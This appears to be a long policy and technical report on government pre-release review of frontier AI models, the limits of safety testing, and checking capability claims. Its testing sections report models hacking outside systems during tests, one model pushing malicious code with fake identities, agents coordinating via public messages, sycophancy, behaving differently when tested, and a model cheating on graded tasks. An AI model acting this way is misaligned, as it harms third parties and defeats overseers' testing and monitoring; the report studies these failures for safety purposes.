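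The legal argument depends on the meaning of "release". Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user only sends questions and gets answers, without seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

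Commerce could reply that access does give away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of Fable's answers. The essay counters that engineers can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules still exempt finished programs from this kind of control. That seems right, at least for users inside the United States. A customer sued on June 23, but a court may never settle the question now that the controls are gone.

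#### How voluntary the testing is now

The June order bars the use of its terms as a licensing system, but ten days later the government imposed a licence under a different law. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary process. A laboratory that declines to take part therefore risks government action.

Sources differ on whether the government requested or required the limited first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Information described it as a response to a government request, while *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated". Google also gave the government its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model before the July 21 release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

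### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training. The 145-day training run in the earlier example, with 5×10^26 operations, would pass that threshold on its third day. The Commission could learn of a model months before launch, while California learns of it by launch day.

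Before putting such a model on the European market, the developer must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, the source of the 20-business-day standard for outside testers, also promise to send the Commission a safety report on each model. After release, the developer must keep assessing the risks and report serious incidents.

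Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, a far stronger incentive than California's. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

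The Act gives the Commission an explicit power of withdrawal, with rules for using it, but no veto before launch. Before demanding any measures, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the company. By comparison, Anthropic reportedly got 90 minutes in June.

The American order also cut off Europeans' access to Fable 5, and Europe's own powers did not help them. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using the model.

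Britain has no equivalent law. UK AISI can test a model before release only if the laboratory lets it, and it can't delay a launch. It may also have to wait until the US government has had access. According to Nolan, an administration official told Axios in June that any future model more capable than Mythos would need to go through the US government before release. The executive order puts the government ahead of "other trusted partners", and Axios found it unclear whether foreign governments could be partners. If Britain had to wait for the full 30 days, laboratories would have to release later or give UK AISI less time than the few days it had with Claude Opus 4.6.

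### Should governments review models before release?

Laboratories currently judge whether their own products are safe enough to sell. A government earns nothing from a launch, and its testers may know about attacks and vulnerable systems that companies aren't entitled to know about. Early access also lets officials warn power companies or banks before attackers get the same model. These are good reasons for governments to test models, but their tests can miss problems. Two governments had examined Fable 5 before its launch, and Amazon's researchers still broke through a safeguard within days of its release.

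The usual objection is delay. A draft of the June order allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A fixed wait doesn't make releases less frequent. At the recent pace of progress, a 30-day wait would leave customers with models about 1.2 points weaker on Epoch AI's index. That loss is modest, and it is smaller if the government tests while the laboratory is still running its own tests.

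A long review could overwhelm the testers, though. If the seven laboratories submitted every main release, a 90-day review would leave about 12 models in the queue at any time. The classified threshold should keep most of the cheaper models out of the queue.

Expertise is a more serious problem. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody outside the NSA can catch a mistake, because the agency helps write the benchmark and its director decides which models meet it. The paper proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, which don't depend on the developers' money. This would take extra time, but the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff. CAISI has also had problems. One director, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out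 after four days.

The White House has kept both the benchmark and the testing procedure secret. Hiding the benchmark is justified, because a company that knew the exact questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the questions might also help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, since the government could publish the time limits, the criteria for trusted partners and the consequences of a bad result without revealing the questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published.

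Secrecy also favours the largest companies, because they have read the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the August previews mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, although Forlini's sources say some smaller companies attended one meeting. A small developer that can't find out whether its model is covered may have to delay its launch or risk a letter like Anthropic's. Trusted partners also get a head start in using the strongest models, and the order sets no public criteria for choosing these partners. Publishing the rules would fix much of this. California's revenue threshold shows that a law can also spare small companies the heaviest duties.

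Officials may also use a power to block or withdraw models for political reasons. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the Fable order. But Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. It is impossible to tell from a private letter that gives no detailed reasons. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts, which neither the June order nor the export rules provide.

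## What pre-release tests can miss

A laboratory that releases a model because it passed its tests is relying on an inference: the model did nothing unacceptable in testing, so it will do nothing unacceptable in use. The inference depends on five premises:

- The version people get is the version the laboratory tested.
- The tests cover the situations that matter.
- The tests bring out what the model can do.
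- Harm can begin only at release.
- The model behaves in tests as it will in use.

If one of these is false, the model may still be safe, but its test results no longer show that it is. Cases since April 2025 cast doubt on all five.

### The version people get

Outside testers often work on a checkpoint that differs from the final model. Customers can also get something different from the tested version even when the weights never change. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made several Claude models give worse answers, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

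One fault began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Users sent to a wrong server tended to stay there, so some had constant trouble while others noticed nothing. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third, caused by a compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a chip), sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

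Anthropic had checks that should have caught such problems, including benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial runs with small groups of users. They failed partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Small faults are also hard to see in a benchmark score. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right. If 0.8% of its requests go to the wrong server and it gets all of those wrong, its score falls by about 0.6 points, which is less than the score's standard error of about 1.3 points.

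Users began complaining in early August, before tests had detected a problem, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It began deploying a fix for the routing fault only on September 4 and had completed the rollout to its own platforms by September 16. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

These faults made Claude less useful rather than more dangerous, but safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security findings, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which worsened its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A test before launch can show how well a classifier works, but not whether it will cover all the traffic it should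 for the next year.

### Situations nobody tested

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why pre-release testing did not stop the update.

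OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. Some staff who tried the new model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results, despite the staff's concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

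The A/B tests were badly suited to finding this fault because one of their measures of success was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added a training reward based on these same ratings, which OpenAI thinks can favour agreeable answers. If people like flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and that flattery then improves its A/B test results. A larger trial would have reduced the margin of error but not this bias.

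By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

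The update kept GPT-4o's name and wasn't a jump in dangerous capability, so there was no reason to stop it under a safety framework based on capability thresholds. At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about harm by malicious users. OpenAI had some tests for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used them mainly to track progress.

OpenAI then promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early. The promise about testers' judgement is probably the most valuable, because testers can notice faults that a sycophancy test isn't designed to find. OpenAI's later method of replaying old conversations can also reveal unexpected faults.

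### What the model can do

Completing a task proves that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers need tasks so hard that the model fails them even when its full ability is drawn out, and they are running out of such tasks.

Before Claude Mythos 5 launched in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR couldn't establish one. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success, and because its abilities seemed roughly in line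 with the existing trend. These reasons are sensible, but they depend much more on judgement than a failed test would.

In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 but ran only a few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This may well have been a better use of the time than running hurried new tests. But if Anthropic had failed to bring out some ability in its own tests, METR would have had little chance of noticing.

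Laboratories have also used softer evidence, such as surveys. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found the survey nearly worthless as evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

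METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, and that conclusion seems to have been right. METR agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field of research. If METR had only had the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

### Harm before release

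Safety tests before sale make sense for products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that powerful AI models are different because they can harm the public while still inside the company. Somebody could steal the weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals its developers never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. If the company is already using the model internally, a test just before release comes too late to prevent these harms.

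METR also pointed out that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from the market or stop using it internally, but someone can still steal the weights for as long as they exist. METR therefore considered testing before release necessary but not sufficient. It wanted laboratories to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test it before widespread internal use, and improve their security and monitoring. It also wanted them to publish their rules for handling unreleased models and to protect whistleblowers.

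This argument was mostly theoretical when METR made it. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reported that the models acted without human direction. The breach also led to the discovery that OpenAI had for months been training models with access to what was in effect a shared message board, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. OpenAI's pauses in training followed.

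On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

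Anthropic found these three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5. A test brought out seriously harmful behaviour in an early version of the model, but Anthropic didn't find out until about seven months later. The evidence already existed and nobody had looked at it, so more testing wouldn't have helped.

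#### The UK AISI incident

Between July 25 and 28, UK AISI was testing how well seven models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. On July 28 it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that UK AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

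In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and some of those agents found the messages and used what it had left behind.

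Mythos 5 had been available to vetted partners since June and GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when the incident happened, but the same harm could have occurred in a pre-release test. The incident is also evidence of what Anthropic's own tests had missed. In June the company had rated Mythos 5's alignment risk as very low. Less than two months later, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). However, UK AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers wouldn't have had the same version.

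None of the other five models did anything similar, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each on average. A model that misbehaves in a fifth of its runs would still behave well in all nine about 13% of the time.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as it normally did. It hadn't told them to avoid manipulating people and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The tasks were nearly impossible, which may also have encouraged extreme measures. The instructions for some tasks mistakenly ruled out the part of the network the agent needed for the intended solution, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

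UK AISI now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access. It also planned live monitoring that can block an action, and tests designed on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes both Anthropic's incidents and UK AISI's to poor operational security and to the models themselves, which were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task and reasoned their way to conclusions that let them continue.

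Better elicitation makes this kind of accident more likely. Testers turn off safeguards and encourage persistence because they want to know the most a model can do, so a dangerous model may be most dangerous during the test. Testing earlier, as METR advises, doesn't solve this problem, because an early test needs a secure environment just as much as a late one.

### Whether a model behaves the same outside a test

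Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will look too good. In the simplest case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test:

observed rate of misbehaviour = m × (1 − a)

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers would observe a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure. Running the test a thousand more times would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but no closer to 2%.

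A model might recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so counting how often it mentions a test there can underestimate how often it recognises one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK AISI test shows that a model can also mistake a real situation for a test and behave worse because of it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), a study for UK AISI, recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but weaker patterns.

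Telling Mythos 5 that its targets were real people did little to stop its attacks. In Anthropic's experiments, researchers restarted the model from the middle or later stages of its attack, and it stopped by itself in only 2% of cases. When they added evidence that the targets were real people, it stopped in 5%, Tech Times UK reports. UK AISI repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but this didn't reduce the rate of attacks.

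These results suggest that the belief in a simulation was more of an excuse than a cause, but UK AISI cautions that its evidence is inconclusive. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because dismissing every such case would have meant dismissing the one in which the target was a real maintainer.

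Newer Claude models attacked much less often in the same kind of test. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that the newer models also wrote more often that they were being tested, and UK AISI can't rule out that this made them cautious. Either could explain the low attack rates. To tell them apart, testers would need situations that a model can't distinguish from real work, and these get harder to build as models improve.

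### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report covered its models as of July 15, 2026, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall, which the report calls Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based partly on examples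 that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

Their doubt about the methods matters more than their agreement about the risk, because a good test result is reassuring only if a dangerous model would have done worse. Suppose one model in ten is dangerously misaligned and the tests pass 95% of the safe ones. If the tests miss 30% of the dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 3.4%. If they miss 80%, a pass lowers it only to about 8.6%. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real miss rate, which is a large part of the problem.

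An argument from limited ability also gets weaker with each stronger model, and Anthropic has released several models since July 15.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the company's review.

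### Testing earlier and monitoring for longer

One response to these failures is to test models during training. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote after the Hugging Face breach that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a smart misaligned model to cause harm during training or internal tests. Laboratories have partly accepted this argument. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment and monitoring during training and testing, and OpenAI now restricts its staff's use of a new model until it passes alignment tests.

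Earlier tests give a laboratory more time to react, but they still depend on people understanding the environment a model is in. OpenAI missed the shared message board for months. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thinks earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders.

A laboratory can also monitor a model after release and fix problems its tests missed. This worked fairly well for a GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began to roll back four days after its first release. Public use can also strengthen the case that a model is safe. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

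Monitoring works best for faults that are common, easy to notice and reversible. It can't undo a successful attack, and a laboratory can't recall weights it has published. A lack of reported incidents is also weak evidence of safety if nobody is looking properly. Anthropic took seven months to find the January break-in and eleven months to notice the gap in its classifiers.

In June, METR (2026) suggested that periodically assessing a whole company looks more promising than judging each model at its public release. Events in the following months support this view. Misconfigured test environments and unread transcripts are faults in how a company works, and they can affect several models at once. Outsiders who examine only the latest checkpoint are unlikely to find them.

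But wider access doesn't guarantee clear answers. METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal evidence for its study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Periodic assessments can also miss a model that a company trains and releases between assessments, so each important release would still need its own tests.

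## How claims about capability are checked

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. The nonprofit foundation behind the test published its own results the same day, which also included a score of 62.7% for the model. Both scores are correct, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they come from different test conditions.

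### What a claim has to specify

Outsiders can check a claim about a model's ability only if they can repeat the measurement. To do so, they need to know the model snapshot, the exact test, the scaffold, the reasoning budget (how much reasoning the model may do before it answers), the number of attempts per question, and the grader.

ARC Prize's results for Astra show how much two of these, the scaffold and the reasoning budget, can matter.

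| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. Astra has twelve scores on ARC-AGI-3, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%, and someone could truthfully report any of them as "Astra's score" without specifying the test setup. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little.

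The standard scaffold is better for comparing laboratories because every model gets the same minimal software. The adapter shows what Astra can do with the tools OpenAI designed for it. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage with the standard scaffold, but it now publishes both results, clearly labeled.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly draws attention to the gap, but its headline overstates the point. Even Astra's lower score was far higher than the spring scores of GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%), which ARC Prize reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

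Reports of a test score need to give the test's version as well as its name. In early September, many comparisons showed Claude Fable 5.1 beating GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on a widely used independent index. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) traced those figures to an outdated version of the index. On the current version the models tied at 53, a result that Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* attributes to Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on each new model.

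The grader can matter just as much. METR roughly halved its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon after human reviewers caught the model cheating.

### Attempts and error margins

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task in a test. Its score depends on how the testers count its attempts.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.6 | 60% |
| At least two of three attempts correct | 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 | 65% |
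| At least one of four correct | 1 − 0.4⁴ | 97% |
| All four correct | 0.6⁴ | 13% |

If a model has a 60% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts and a 13% chance of solving it all four times. The 97% figure is useful to someone who can tell which attempt worked, such as a programmer with good automatic tests. Someone asking a medical question usually can't tell, so the 60% figure is more relevant. A company that wants the same job done correctly every day might care most about the 13% figure.

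These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard. If the model always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, every scoring rule gives 60%. Real tests fall between these two cases. OpenAI built a new test because Astra might have seen an older one in training. Astra scored 88.0% on the new test with one attempt and 99.2% with up to four.

Chance also affects which questions end up in a test. The usual 95% margin of error is

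margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a margin of about 3.5 points either way.

Testers can compare two models on the same set of questions by looking at the questions that only one of them solves. If model A alone solves 35 of 500 questions and model B alone solves 25, A leads by 2 percentage points. The margin of error on that lead is about 3 points, so B could still be the better model.

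Margins of error are much larger on small tests. Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath mathematics test, has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 about 75%. On the 41 private problems, that is a difference of about five problems, and each score has a margin of error of 10 points or more. Astra's 98% on Tier 4 corresponds to missing one of the 41.

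Few launch announcements give margins of error, but some leaderboards do. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% ± 4.7 on a test of professional tasks and the more expensive Opus 5.5 at 73.5% ± 4.9. Sonnet ranks first, but its lead is smaller than either margin, so these results don't show that it is the better model.

### Methods of checking and who uses them

The simplest check is to rerun a public test under known conditions. Artificial Analysis does this for many models, which makes their scores comparable. A rerun can expose a misleading figure, but it can't show whether the model's training data included the answers.

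Outsiders may also be unable to reproduce a laboratory's setup. Epoch AI measured OpenAI's o3-mini at 11% on FrontierMath, while OpenAI had announced at least 25%. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch AI wrote that they did not know how OpenAI had produced the higher score. It might have involved extreme computing power, tools, a special scaffold or a vote among many attempts. The commenter was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from the model.

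Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, needs separate checks. A tester can give a model the start of a question and see whether it recites the rest, or change the numbers in a question and see whether the model still solves it. Another method compares old questions with new ones of similar difficulty. If a model gets 85% of 200 old questions right but only 70% of 200 new ones, the 15-point gap is well above the margin of error of about 8 points. Either the model had seen some of the old questions or the new ones are harder than the testers thought. A small gap doesn't prove that the training data was clean, because a model can benefit from having seen a discussion of a problem without being able to recite it.

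Private questions prevent most contamination. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI gives each model a Python tool and up to a million tokens per problem, and forces it to answer once it has used 660,000 of them. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and an incorrect or missing answer scores zero.

Private test questions don't always stay hidden from the laboratory, because testing a hosted model means sending the questions through the laboratory's computers. ARC Prize calls its main test set "semi-private" partly for this reason.

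OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which complicates its use in testing OpenAI's models. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, by Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which form the core of the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. A verbal promise is weak protection, and a better safeguard is the separate set of problems that Epoch AI kept from OpenAI. If an OpenAI model does much worse on those than on equally hard problems that OpenAI has, its training probably benefited from the access.

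Blind comparison measures which answers people prefer. On the website LMArena, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the chance that model A beats model B is roughly

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time. A lead of 20 points means about 53%, and it takes around 1,200 votes between the two models to distinguish that from an even match. This method is good at capturing tone and clarity, which are hard to grade automatically. But people can prefer a wrong or flattering answer, as OpenAI learned from its GPT-4o update.

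To estimate a model's time horizon, METR finds out how long skilled people take to do each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the model succeeds half the time. If h is 6 hours and b is 0.9, it succeeds on about 83% of one-hour tasks and 22% of 24-hour tasks. The result is easier to interpret than a percentage on an unfamiliar test, but most of the tasks involve software, so it says less about other work. The method also needs tasks that the best models fail, and METR could no longer find an upper bound for Claude Mythos 5.

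The most expensive method is to give models real work and have experts grade the results as they would grade a colleague's. Epoch AI started doing this for its own work in 2026.

| Organisation | Main methods | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Private questions, reruns, graded real work | Grants and commissioned work, including from OpenAI |
| Artificial Analysis | Reruns | Subscriptions and private testing for companies |
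| METR | Time horizons | Donations, with free model access from laboratories |
| ARC Prize | Semi-private puzzles | Donations |
| LMArena | Blind comparison | Investors and paid evaluations for companies |
| CAISI | Reruns and its own tests | US government |

Most of these organisations depend in some way on the companies they check. Even Epoch AI's capability index grew out of research that Google DeepMind supported, though Epoch AI has full rights over the index. CAISI doesn't need the laboratories' money, but it belongs to a department that promotes American industry, and its published evaluations have included comparisons of Chinese models with American ones. These ties are a good reason to want a second check by someone with different interests, though they don't prove that any result is wrong.

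### o3 and the model nobody could use

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a FrontierMath score above 25%, when no other model had solved more than 2% of the problems. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said the model had reached this level "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Epoch AI tested the public version in April 2025 and found that it scored about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took the discrepancy as a reason to examine AI benchmarks more closely.

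Chance can't explain a gap this large between the two scores, since the margins of error were about 6 points for OpenAI's and 3.5 for Epoch AI's. Differences between the tests may explain it. OpenAI probably used more computing power per problem. It may also have used a different set of problems, because an early version of FrontierMath had 180 and the later one had 290. The model had also changed. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, ARC Prize wrote that the public o3 was "a different model", tuned for chat and products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public version for speed and practical use.

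In December, the independent organisation ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, using questions the public couldn't see. The preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. The result was accurate, but customers never got that model. The public o3 scored 53% at medium reasoning effort.

OpenAI had partly disclosed the difference. Its December announcement included both the higher FrontierMath score, which most people remembered, and a lower one of no more than 10%, close to what Epoch AI later found.

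Outside testers now disclose more about their test conditions. Epoch AI states on FrontierMath's main page that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. ARC Prize publishes the cost, reasoning effort and scaffold of each run. With that information, readers in 2026 could see why Astra had two scores on the day it launched. The differences over o3 had taken four months to come out.

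### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation and didn't release. The version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy didn't match what it expected from companies, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so readers could judge the answers themselves, and changed its rules to require fairer and more reproducible submissions.

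Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of how companies used LMArena. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the months before Llama 4's release. Companies could choose which variant to make public and leave the other scores unpublished.

Choosing the best of many variants can raise a score through luck alone. If 27 equally good variants are each rated with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data from LMArena's comparisons, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. More data helps a laboratory train its models to please LMArena's users. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, though others worked at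 universities.

LMArena replied that it had been open about letting companies test unreleased models, that any company could do so, and that it listed only models the public could use. It also disputed some of the figures, including the share of open models. It argued that a lucky early score doesn't last because it keeps collecting votes after a release.

New votes largely address the problem of luck, because ten times as many of them cut the standard error by about two thirds. But a laboratory that tests 27 variants also learns what kind of answer wins votes, and the same sort of users will keep voting for that kind of answer. The advantage on LMArena is real, but it may not carry over to other uses of the model.

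### Tests that no longer separate models

ARC-AGI-3 was saturated unusually quickly. When it launched in 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to R&D World, but by September Astra had a nearly perfect score with the adapter.

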